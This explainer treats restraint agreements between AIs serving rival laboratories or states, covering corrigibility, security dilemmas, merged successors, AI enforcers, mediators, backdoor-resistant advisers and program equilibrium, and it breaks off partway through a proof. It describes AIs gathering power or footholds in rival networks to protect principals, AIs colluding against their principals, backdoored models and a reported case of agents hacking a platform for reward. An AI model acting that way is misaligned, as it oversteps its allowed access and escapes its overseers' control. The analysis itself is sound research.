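# Mutual restraint agreements between AI systems that serve rivals

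## What problem would an agreement between rival AIs solve?

In a mutual restraint agreement, AI systems that serve rival companies or states each agree to stop gathering some kind of power, such as computing capacity or access to the other side's networks, on condition that the other stops too. The idea is speculative and borrows from game theory, the study of why states arm against one another, and research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off.

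Harrow and Linden are two fictional laboratories competing to build the most capable AI in the world. Each already has an AI that runs much of its research and network security, and each has told that AI to keep the laboratory safe from the other. When Linden orders a large batch of chips, Harrow's AI cannot tell what they are for, so it advises Harrow to reserve more computing capacity, and Harrow agrees. Harrow's AI also starts probing Linden's network, because a foothold there would give early warning of an attack. Linden's AI finds the probe. It cannot tell a foothold for early warning from one for sabotage, so it responds by getting a foothold in Harrow's network. A year later, both laboratories have spent heavily and each could cripple the other in an afternoon, but neither is safer than when it began.

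A restraint agreement between the two AIs might require each laboratory to keep its computing capacity below a stated limit and stay out of the other's network, and allow each AI to check on the other.

### Principals and corrigibility

An AI's *principal* is the person, company or state on whose behalf it acts, so Harrow is its AI's principal. Real agents often have several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user. Their interests may conflict, and deciding whose come first is partly a question of governance. Harrow's directors, engineers and government could all want different things from its AI, but the two-laboratory case leaves out that complication.

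Harrow can presumably also switch its AI off or retrain it. An AI that lets its principal do this is *corrigible*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a common definition from 2015 by the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues, in which such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist.

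Definitions of cooperation with shutdown differ in how much they require. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley requires only that an agent shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button and try neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. Soares and colleagues asked for more, including a tendency to repair safety measures, such as the button, when they break. If a flood cut the cable to the button, an AI that met only Thornley's conditions could leave the cable broken, while one that met the fuller list would repair it.

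An AI is weakly corrigible if it only refrains from resisting its principal's control, and strongly corrigible if it actively helps maintain that control. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one.

### Why an AI that protects its principal might gather power

A broken cable is only one of the things that could stop Harrow from correcting its AI. A thief could copy the model and run it elsewhere, a hostile state could seize the data centre, or Linden could grow strong enough to dictate terms to Harrow. Helping Harrow keep control plausibly includes guarding against these threats. If so, a strongly corrigible AI has reasons to want more computing capacity (to run more copies that watch for intruders), access to other people's systems (to see an attack coming)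 and influence over suppliers and officials. There is no obvious place to stop, because how much is enough depends on how much Linden has, and Linden's AI is reasoning in the same way. This is *protective accumulation*, in which an AI gathers resources or power to keep its principal safe from rivals.

A weakly corrigible AI can end up in the same position for a different reason. Its corrigibility gives it no reason to guard anything, but its instructions may. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein restates the familiar argument that an AI can promote any goal better with more power, autonomy and resources. That argument also applies to the goal "Keep Harrow safe".

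A properly deferential AI would gather only the power its principal allows, which rules out accumulation behind the principal's back but does much less to prevent accumulation that the principal approves. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a research agenda, due to Max Harms, that would train an AI to defer to human control as its sole objective and reward it for behaviour such as surrendering power. An AI like that might well hand everything over if Harrow asked. But deference to Harrow gives it no reason to surrender power that it holds against Linden while Harrow wants it to keep that power. Harrow probably would want that, since the directors have the same fears as their AI.

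Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion without mentioning corrigibility. They argue that states will probably demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and that AIs that do not put gathering power first will probably lose influence to AIs that do. That could end in catastrophe even if every AI does exactly what its state wants. These are predictions that nobody has yet seen tested. The closest evidence they offer is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which they cite as a case of AIs breaking rules in pursuit of reward. The incident makes it more plausible that an AI would take access without permission, but it is not evidence that an AI would do so to protect its principal, because those agents were not protecting anyone.

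### The security dilemma, with numbers

Harrow and Linden were caught in what international relations scholars call a *security dilemma*. One side's attempt to make itself safer makes the other less safe, the other responds in kind, and both end up worse off although neither meant harm. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), following the political scientist Robert Jervis, explain in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that this happens especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI looks like a bad case because the same chips can run a defensive monitor one day and an attack the next. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that present measures of its capabilities are often wrong, so each side has to guess at the other's strength, and wrong guesses are themselves a cause of war.

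A small game shows what an agreement would have to do. Each laboratory either holds back or accumulates, and each gets a score for how well things turn out for it. Harrow's score is listed first.

| | Linden holds back | Linden accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Harrow accumulates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Linden holds back, Harrow gets 4 by accumulating and 3 by holding back. If Linden accumulates, Harrow gets 1 by accumulating and 0 by holding back. Harrow does better by accumulating whatever Linden does, and the same is true for Linden. Both therefore accumulate and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

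A promise alone doesn't help in this game. Even if Linden's AI promises to hold back and Harrow's AI believes it completely, Harrow still does better by accumulating. A penalty of more than 1 point for breaking the agreement would change that. Accumulating alone would be worth less than 3 and joint accumulation less than 0, so holding back would be the better choice whatever the other side does. A restraint agreement in this game therefore needs enforcement, with a penalty larger than the gain from cheating.

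Repeated play can sometimes sustain an agreement without an enforcer. If each laboratory threatens to accumulate in every later round once the other cheats, a laboratory that cheats scores 4 once and then 1 in each round after that, whereas it would have scored 3 every round by cooperating. With these scores, cheating brings no gain as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. But a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work) may not repeat like that. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. In their version, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if, in the meantime, both laboratories do better by developing carefully than by racing. The threat deters less as AGI appears closer.

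If accumulating alone is worth 2 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, Harrow's best choice depends on how likely Linden is to hold back. The payoff might be lower because the victim could strike before the build-up is complete, or because an AI that gathers so much power so quickly could escape its own principal's control. If *p* is the chance that Linden holds back, then holding back gives Harrow 3 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, an average of 3*p*. Accumulating gives an average of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better when 3*p* > *p* + 1, which means *p* is above one half. At exactly one half, the two choices are equal.

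That sum includes no penalty. Harrow wants to hold back if it expects Linden to, and vice versa, so a deal only needs to reassure both sides. But if each expects the other to accumulate, both will, and each will be acting sensibly given what it expects.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this second kind of game a trust dilemma, and they think the race between states to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) is one. In their illustrative table, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the side it betrays gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the table gives the 2 to the cooperator. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other side did, which contradicts their text, so the entries must be in the opposite order.) With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff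 if the chance that the other side cooperates is more than one in nine.

Katzke and Futerman also distinguish two remedies. A commitment changes the payoffs, as the penalty above does. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each side see what the other is doing, which is enough in a trust dilemma because neither side gains by cheating when the other can see it. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, states would have to rely on verification, so it matters a great deal whether the game is a trust dilemma.

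### Which game is it?

Writers disagree about which problem an agreement would solve. Abraham and colleagues give a test for whether the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, their name for a game in which reassurance is enough. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first and *B* the value of getting it second. Let *x* be the chance (below one half) that a careful country beats a hasty one, and let *c* be the harm each country suffers if either hurries. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

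If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, hurrying alone raises a country's expected prize by 2. That is worth doing if the shared cost *c* is 1, but not if it is 3. If the rival is already hurrying, both countries bear the cost anyway, so hurrying is the better reply whatever *c* is. In this model, a greater danger therefore makes restraint possible but never rules out a race.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, contains a simpler version. A side that builds alone gets a prize *W* if the AI turns out well and a loss *D* if it destroys everyone, and both sides get zero if both pause. If the rival pauses, pausing too is better when the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The essayist correctly points out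 that the formula leaves out the pain of losing the race to a rival. This is a useful reply to people who say that the other side's victory would be so bad that no deal is possible.

A larger loss from holding back alone doesn't turn a trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the trust very hard to supply. In the game where lone accumulation is worth 2, if the side that holds back alone gets −8 instead of 0, reassurance still suffices, but the confidence Harrow needs that Linden will hold back rises from 50% to 90%.

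The value of *W* is also open to dispute. One reader of the essay replied that leaders do not weigh outcomes as utilitarians would, and that fast superintelligence could let a leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way may put *W* close to *D*, or above it.

The two sides can also be in different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models one state that leads and one that lags, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe while pausing carries none. Four situations are possible, depending on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning and how bad each state believes a loss of control would be. In one, both states pause of their own accord, in another both race, and in a third the only problem is trust. In the fourth, which Roussel and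 colleagues call subversion, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Reassurance would not help in that case, because the leader would have good reason to doubt it. A table that gives Harrow and Linden the same scores cannot show this situation.

All these models concern states deciding how fast to build AI, and their payoffs are assumed. They apply only partly to AIs that accumulate power on a principal's behalf. Restraint is attractive when accumulating power harms both sides. That shared harm seems large when rivals rush to build more powerful systems that might escape everybody's control. It seems much smaller when an AI gains a hidden foothold in a rival's network or influence over a regulator, because the gain is private and most of the harm falls on the other side. An agreement about cyber access may therefore need enforcement even if an agreement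 about training runs needs only inspection.

### Acquiesce, agree or coerce

Suppose Harrow learns that Linden will probably have a far more powerful AI within two years. Harrow can accept this, seek an agreement before Linden deploys the system, or try to stop Linden by threats or force.

States have sometimes acquiesced to a rival's rise. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it getting the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and Britain let the United States overtake it without a fight. Acquiescence avoids a clash, but Harrow must then live with whatever precautions Linden chose and whatever goals Linden gave its AI.

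Coercion covers sanctions, sabotage and, between states, military strikes. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme, wrecked many centrifuges and delayed the programme but did not end it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, although they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman worry more, because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might judge that it could launch a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres without starting a larger war.

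Agreement looks better than either, if both sides can trust it. Harrow needs a *credible commitment* from Linden, a promise that Harrow has good reason to expect Linden to keep. Harrow needs that commitment before Linden is strong enough to ignore it.

### What the AIs would do in a deal

Humans have always had to make such promises themselves. AI could play several different roles, which are easy to confuse.

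Humans might make a treaty and use AIs as tools to monitor it. Harrow and Linden would sign, and their AIs would read the logs, count the chips and report breaches. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could supply information and help monitor arms control. Humans would still make the promise and decide what to do about a breach.

AIs might also negotiate the terms with each other. Each laboratory would give its AI a *mandate*, which sets out what the AI may offer, accept and disclose. *Freeing Thucydides*, a short post that its author labels speculative, suggests that people need not take part in the details as long as the AIs can construct a deal and people trust the AIs. The post also discusses AIs that hold weapons and enforce the rules.

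Or the AIs might themselves be parties, with their own goals at stake and their own promises to keep. Goldstein analyses AIs this way, as agents with human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He writes about war between AIs and humanity, so applying his analysis to two AIs with rival principals extends it. Whether the AIs are parties matters for a restraint agreement because an AI that is a party might keep the deal after its principal no longer wants to. Linden would find that reassuring, but it might alarm Harrow's directors.

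*Freeing Thucydides* argues that a side that disarms first has no protection if the other then breaks its word. The hope behind these proposals is that AIs can provide the assurance rival states have lacked. An AI might come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, and rival AIs might inspect each other far more closely than governments could. In the table, Harrow and Linden would then both get 3, and each could still correct its own AI.

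Others fear that an agreement cannot deliver all these benefits at once. If Harrow can overrule its AI at any moment, Linden has little reason to rely on what that AI promises. If Harrow cannot, it has gained safety from Linden by giving up control of the system that was supposed to protect it. The AIs might also gather more power in order to bargain from strength, or settle on terms that suit neither laboratory, which is collusion if they act against their principals' wishes or hide what they are doing. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes a further danger: a settlement serves whoever holds power when the AIs make it, and AIs loyal to leaders personally could help those leaders expropriate everyone else permanently. One reader doubted that events would get that far, because as the stakes rise, each side's fear of losing could become intolerable before any deal is ready. The reader wanted proponents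 to show that AI improves coordination faster than it raises the danger of somebody taking everything.

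## What have people proposed that the AIs agree to?

The simplest restraint agreement is a list of promises. Harrow's AI and Linden's AI would each promise to stay out of the other's network and to advise its own laboratory against buying more than an agreed number of chips. Promises alone will not hold if either side gains by breaking them, so most proposals go further. The two AIs could combine their goals in a single new system, give weapons to an AI that punishes cheating, have a neutral AI work out the terms and judge disputes, or base the deal on advice from an AI that both sides believe.

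### Merging into a joint successor

Wei Dai's mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each hides things from the other. Merging removes some of these problems but adds what economists call agency costs, the waste that arises because managers and staff have their own aims.

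Dai suggested that AIs could merge without the constant monitoring of staff that a merged company needs. Two AIs would build a third, called a *joint successor*, design it to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would have to check the successor only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, presumably because both builders can watch every part go in. If he is right, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a single AI.

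Each AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the successor chooses the outcome with the highest weighted average of the two scores. Suppose the successor will have enough computing capacity for one big project, either searching for new drugs or designing cheaper power stations. Harrow's AI scores drugs at 10 and power stations at 3, while Linden's AI scores them at 4 and 9. With equal weights, drugs average 7 and power stations 6, so the successor searches for drugs. If Linden's AI had bargained its weight up to 0.6, drugs would average 6.4 and power stations 6.6, so the successor would choose power stations. If a fight would leave each AI with a score of 2, both prefer either project to fighting.

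The AIs still have to agree on the weights, which mean nothing until they also agree on a scale for their scores. If Harrow's AI doubled all its scores, its preferences would stay the same, but drugs would win again even with Linden's weight at 0.6. Merging therefore still requires the AIs to bargain over who gets what, but only once.

In this example, the AI that loses the argument still gets something it values a little. Dai (2008) later described a case in which the loser gets nothing, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI wants the universe full of paperclips and the other wants it full of staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half each, so both could gain from a deal.

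Now suppose they build a successor that adds the two scores together, with, say, a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target or a 94% chance of reaching the staple target. The successor will make paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to merge.

A coin toss would be fairer, since it gives each AI about a 47% chance of getting what it wants. But a successor that maximises the sum would choose paperclips instead, because it values them at 0.95 and the toss at 0.945. In standard decision theory, a gamble between two options is never worth more than the better option. Two AIs that are perfectly rational by the standard definition may therefore be able to agree only on a successor that is irrational by that definition.

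There are ways round this, but they have drawbacks. The AIs could adjust the weights until the two targets tie and tell the successor to break ties with a coin. But if the successor then learnt that staples were slightly easier to make than expected, it would drop paperclips altogether. Or the AIs could toss the coin first and then build a successor devoted to the winner's goal. That successor would be rational, but the losing AI would still hold its assets after the toss and could back out. The deal is safe only if the AIs hand over their assets before the toss, and then they need the coin-tossing successor that standard theory counts as irrational.

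Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind, so at least one is wrong. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, so it tries. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and keep its money. Both AIs would predict this and refuse to merge.

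AIs from rival laboratories could easily disagree like this, for example about whether a new defence will work. One fix is to let the weights shift over time towards whichever AI predicted events better. In effect, the AIs would bet their shares of the successor on their beliefs, and an AI that is confident in its beliefs should be willing to bet. Dai concluded more generally that a theory made for individual decision-makers is inadequate for an AI that represents a group.

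AIs may not even have goals that they can separate from the rest of the system and combine. Today's systems are neural networks, and nobody can read a utility function off any part of one. Developers might come to favour AIs with separable goals if such AIs cooperate much more easily, but that is a guess about designs that don't exist.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal if someone trustworthy checked that each had done so. He noticed that the process might stop when only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to do the checking. Harrow and Linden are in much the same position, because there is no neutral party that both trust.

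Dai's AIs have no principals and own what they hand over, whereas Harrow's AI doesn't own Harrow's chips. A legitimate merger would need the consent of the directors, who would be giving up their assets and their AI in return for a fixed share of influence over the successor's goals. An AI that its principal can shut down might not be able to merge at all with one that nobody can shut down. It would be strange for a board to agree to this merely to avoid an expensive rivalry, but it makes more sense when the alternative is ruin.

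### An AI that holds the weapons

States might give up less if they kept their goals and most of their property and handed over only their *hard power*, their means of forcing others to do things. *Freeing Thucydides* describes such a settlement and credits the underlying idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The title refers to the danger of war when a rising state threatens to overtake a dominant one. The rising state cannot guarantee how it will act once it is stronger, so the dominant state may prefer to fight while it can still win.

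The argument starts from the premise that war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger would win a war four times in five, and each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 65 to the stronger state and 5 to the weaker. These figures are the *disagreement point*, what each party gets if bargaining fails. Any split that gives the stronger state between 65 and 95 is better for both than war.

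If the prize can't be divided, the states can hold a lottery in which the stronger has an 80% chance of winning. But if the stronger state loses the draw, it can still go to war. If it always does, the weaker state keeps the prize only by winning both the draw and the war, which happens 4% of the time instead of 20%. The weaker state therefore has little reason to sign, even though both would be better off if the lottery were binding.

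Rival great powers lack an *enforcer*, a system with enough power to detect and punish breaches. Within a country the state does this job, which is why strangers can rely on each other's contracts. The American states created an enforcer when they gave a federal government control of hard power, but rival great powers have never all trusted an institution with that much force. An AI might qualify if it could guarantee its conduct as firmly as the post hopes. States might also be able to share secrets with it safely, which matters because they exaggerate their strength and hide their weaknesses, and so fail to find settlements that both sides would accept.

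The first of the post's two conditions is that the AIs can construct such a deal, and several things could stop them. A country might forbid its AIs to bargain, but its leaders could then bargain themselves or use other AIs, so the ban would have to bind the leaders too. Incompatible goals are less of an obstacle, because a lottery can settle a dispute between them. Spite is a bigger obstacle because it narrows the range of splits both sides would accept. If each state in the example disliked the other's gains half as much as it liked its own, that range would shrink from 65–95 to 75–85. If it disliked them just as much, the only acceptable split would be 80, which is no better than war for either side. The post treats that extreme as rather contrived, but milder spite is fairly common between rivals and would still leave them less to bargain over.

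Checking the enforcer is harder. Inspecting its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the AI does, doesn't show how it will behave. Somebody could sabotage a successor while helping to train it, and every method of checking would itself need checking. The post argues that verification only has to be good enough for an agreement, not perfect, particularly if the alternative is terrible. Rival AIs could train the enforcer together, inspect each other's weights or keep weights in joint custody. None of this is possible with human officials. The post concludes that sufficiently powerful AIs could check an enforcer well enough, but describes this as a guess.

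The second condition is that people trust the AIs. According to the post, this trust would likely grow out of ordinary use. As armies and economies automate, leaders will already depend on AIs for critical work, and those same AIs will negotiate the deal and explain to their leaders why it is better than the alternative. Leaders would need only enough trust to believe that the deal is better than a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

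This seems to me the weaker half of the argument. Years of watching an AI run supply lines give a general good evidence that it can do that job, but poor evidence that an AI would hold weapons impartially, including against the general's own side. If the AI that made the deal also explains it, the leader has nobody independent to ask.

The post leaves open when any of this might become possible. It might not take superhuman ability: "A billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice". But building the deals and the trust could be slow, and one country could win outright first. Either way, the post predicts that hard power will end up with a single global holder, which might be a country that outgrew its rivals or an enforcer they agreed on.

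States could begin with small agreements and add to them, without first signing a grand treaty. The post predicts that these would build towards comprehensive and permanent agreements, perhaps very fast. It argues that if a settlement acceptable to everyone exists, everyone would rather rule out their weapons for good than leave the outcome open to future challenge. But a state that expects to be much stronger in ten years would want temporary terms now and better ones later, unless a permanent deal compensated it for the strength it expects to gain.

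The permanence also makes the proposal alarming, because it would preserve any unfairness in the original terms. An AI enforcer would not die of old age or have an outside rival to overthrow it. The parties might leave culture and public debate open, or lock those in too if they cared more about keeping their preferred outcome than about staying flexible.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether it was too hopeful. The reader who feared disaster before any deal was ready disputed its claim that higher stakes add to the pressure to negotiate. Higher stakes do add to that pressure, but they also make it more tempting to strike first. Another reader thought that futurists underrate deals. If powerful parties can settle matters by agreement, competition no longer decides which values survive, and it is less likely to slowly push humans aside. This is reassuring only if the settlement also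 protects what humans want.

### Neutral mediators and arbitrators

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, describes tools that could help rivals reach and keep agreements without giving anyone weapons. Each side would have an AI delegate that learns what its side wants and returns with questions when something important comes up. The delegates would talk through a neutral AI mediator, which would receive each side's secrets, search for deals that both sides would like, and propose them without revealing those secrets. A trusted third party could run the mediator or, where the stakes are higher, it could run as transparent code with cryptographic protection.

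Suppose Harrow and Linden are negotiating a common ceiling on chips. Harrow, which is ahead, could accept any ceiling of 50,000 or more. Linden, which is behind, could accept any ceiling of 70,000 or less. Each tells the mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator proposes the midpoint, 60,000. Human negotiators might never agree on that number, because neither side would admit its real limit to the other.

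Both sides still have a reason to lie to the mediator. If Harrow claims that it needs at least 64,000, the midpoint rises to 67,000, which suits Harrow better. If Linden also lies, claiming that it can accept no more than 58,000, the mediator sees no overlap and reports that no deal is possible, though many were. Forethought acknowledges that impossibility theorems rule out a perfect fix, because a mediator that always finds the good deals will sometimes reward lying. The realistic aim is a mediator that rarely rewards lying, or one that makes it hard to tell when lying would help.

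An AI arbitrator could settle disputes about a deal. The parties would first confirm that it understood the contract. In a dispute, it would gather documents and logs, interview both sides, simulate a debate between the reasonable views, and publish its decision with reasons. It could then carry out the decision itself, for example by releasing money the parties had deposited. A party that disagreed could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, pay more for human auditors, and finally go to court. Proponents hope that cheap rulings would make many deals worthwhile that are now too expensive to police.

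An AI auditor could do something similar for secrets. Harrow and Linden would agree on the questions, the auditor would read all of Harrow's records, and both would receive its answers and a statement of how good its access had been. The auditor's operators would then delete the records. A human inspector can't forget what she has seen, even if she promises to keep it secret, so this is one of the clearer cases where an AI can offer something that a human institution can't.

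Forethought thinks that present language models can already do basic versions of the arbitrator's work but lack the judgement needed for high-stakes cases. The models don't know how to weigh conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and nobody can yet verify their neutrality to the standard required. High-stakes negotiation also needs better security than anybody can provide today. Forethought suggests practising on small matters, such as the temperature of an office. This is sensible, but success there would be weak evidence that AI mediation would work between rival states, whose intelligence agencies would try much harder to corrupt a mediator than any office worker would. The secrecy that lets enemies negotiate safely would be just as useful to companies fixing prices or officers planning a coup.

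### An adviser that both sides believe

Most of these tools assume an AI that neither side has corrupted. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might develop, discussed how rivals could come to trust the same AI's answers. In his account, the AI would mostly advise. Two governments would each ask it what would happen under a proposed treaty and accept its answers, but people would still decide whether to sign.

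Shulman thinks the problem is fairly easy once everybody knows how to build advanced AI, because each government can train its own adviser and compare answers. The hard case comes earlier, when one side is well ahead. The side that is behind can't judge the leader's AI, and the leader doesn't want to hand over the weights because they are the source of its bargaining power.

Even if the weaker side had the weights, it would have to worry about a *backdoor*, a hidden feature that makes the AI behave normally until it receives a particular signal and then serve somebody else. Shulman compared this to Windows. If it contained secret access for American spies, Russian or Chinese experts might find one flaw, but they could not be sure of finding them all. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that each side could inspect the training data and repeat the training to see whether it produced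 the same AI. Shulman thought this too optimistic, since people have slipped deliberate vulnerabilities into open-source projects that anybody could read. A fuller record of the training does help, because it leaves more places where a cheater might make a mistake.

His most interesting suggestion is a way for a weaker AI to get useful answers from a stronger one that it doesn't trust. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it. If Harrow's AI claims that Linden could still defend its network with 60,000 chips, Linden's weaker AI may be unable to work that out, but it can ask for the calculation and check the steps. It can also ask the same question in different ways to see whether the answers agree, and require Harrow's AI to commit to a prediction before a test. The rules are meant to let an honest AI make its case and to catch a dishonest one, even when the AI being questioned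 is more capable than its examiner.

The evidence for this is thin. Shulman cited an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which researchers had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested ways to get correct programs from it without letting the backdoors through. By his account, they made some progress but did not fully succeed. GPT-4 is now far behind the best systems, and a program is usually easier to test than a claim about what a rival state will do next year.

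Believing the same facts could still make rivals much more willing to hold back. In an earlier interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman imagined researchers proving that an AI was planning to seize power. Each government would have more reason to slow down and would expect the other to do the same, because both could see the evidence. In the trust game between Harrow and Linden, that would make accumulating alone less attractive and make each side think the other more likely to hold back. A slower pace would also give them time for tit for tat, in which each side continues to hold back as long as it sees the other doing so. But Shulman thought that as safeguards improved and the estimated danger fell to 1% or 0.1%, people might round it down to zero and start racing again.

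Shulman's proposals also cover AIs that do more than give advice. If AIs replace soldiers and police, he wants rival factions to audit them jointly and a large supermajority to approve the motives their makers give them. Such AIs would refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. He was thinking mainly of domestic coups, but he applied similar reasoning to AI that several states develop under a treaty. That AI should not betray the project on behalf of any one state, which would make it close to an enforcer.

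### What the principals hand over, and whether they can take it back

| Proposal | What leaves the principals' hands | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint successor (Dai) | All the information and assets that their AIs control | No, unless the builders include a way to do so |
| Enforcer (*Freeing Thucydides*) | Hard power, and possibly more as agreements grow | Not one side alone, and probably not at all |
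| Mediator and arbitrator (Forethought) | Secrets, deposits and the first ruling on disputes | Mostly: they approve the terms and can appeal, but can't recall a leaked secret |
| Shared adviser (Shulman) | Access to an AI, and some influence over decisions | Yes for the advice, but not for weights that the other side has copied |

The first two proposals are the most demanding because they try to remove the means of cheating. The other two leave those means in place and try to make cheating less tempting or easier to notice. Forethought's arbitrator could take a deposit from Harrow, but it could not stop Harrow from building a data centre worth more than the deposit. A deposit may therefore be too little in a prisoner's dilemma with large stakes, though a good auditor might be enough in a trust dilemma.

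The right to withdraw can also lose its value without anybody abolishing it. Harrow's directors may keep a formal power to appeal to human auditors, but if the arbitrator rules on thousands of technical disputes a day, the directors will understand few of the rulings and overturn fewer. A government that uses AIs to run its army may find that the only people who could advise it on leaving an agreement rely on those AIs. Small agreements could become permanent because people depend on them, even if nobody wanted the permanent settlement that *Freeing Thucydides* predicts.

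## How could one AI make a promise that another can rely on?

In the first game between Harrow and Linden, a bare promise to hold back fails because breaking it carries no penalty. An enforcer or a deposit could add a penalty from outside. Software also allows a different kind of promise, in which Linden shows Harrow the program that will make Linden's decision, and Harrow's program can read it before deciding.

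Suppose now that each laboratory submits a program to choose for it. Each program receives the other's source code and decides whether its laboratory holds back or accumulates. Game theorists call holding back *cooperating* and accumulating *defecting*. The scores are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector against 0 for the other side. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither laboratory could score more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004, but it is older. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, says that it dates from about 1984 and that later writers reinvented it several times.

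### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The early papers all found the same simple program. It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If both laboratories submit it, each scores 3. If Linden submits anything else, Harrow's program defects and Linden scores 1 at best, so Linden has no reason to switch. Harrow's program supplies the penalty that a restraint agreement needs, even if the game is played only once.

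Unfortunately, the programs must be identical to the last character. Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space would break the arrangement, and so would writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* gives the example of an added comment, which has no effect on what a program does.

That paper, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), calls the arrangement highly fragile. Harrow and Linden would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. They might manage that for a two-line program, but hardly for a program that controls a laboratory's computing.

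*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to write the list, and every partner on it would have to accept the program in return. A looser test is easier to cheat. Oesterheld, talking to Filan, recalled an early tournament in which many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

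### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof starts from the other program's code and the rules of arithmetic and proceeds by formal steps that a computer can check.

Nobody can cheat FairBot as long as its proof rules prove only true statements. If Linden's program is going to defect, FairBot cannot find a proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too. Linden then scores 1, whereas it would score 3 with a program that provably cooperates.

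When FairBot meets FairBot, both programs cooperate. This is not obvious, because each is searching for a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes' discussion, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would run out and the programs would defect.

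The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a proof system can show that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. This doesn't make everything provable, because a proof system can't in general show that its own proofs are reliable, so the condition is hard to meet. Two FairBots meet it because of how they work. Let A be the statement "Harrow's program cooperates with Linden's" and B the statement "Linden's program cooperates with Harrow's".

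1. Harrow's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B has a proof, A is true. In the same way, if A has a proof, B is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. Any proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B.
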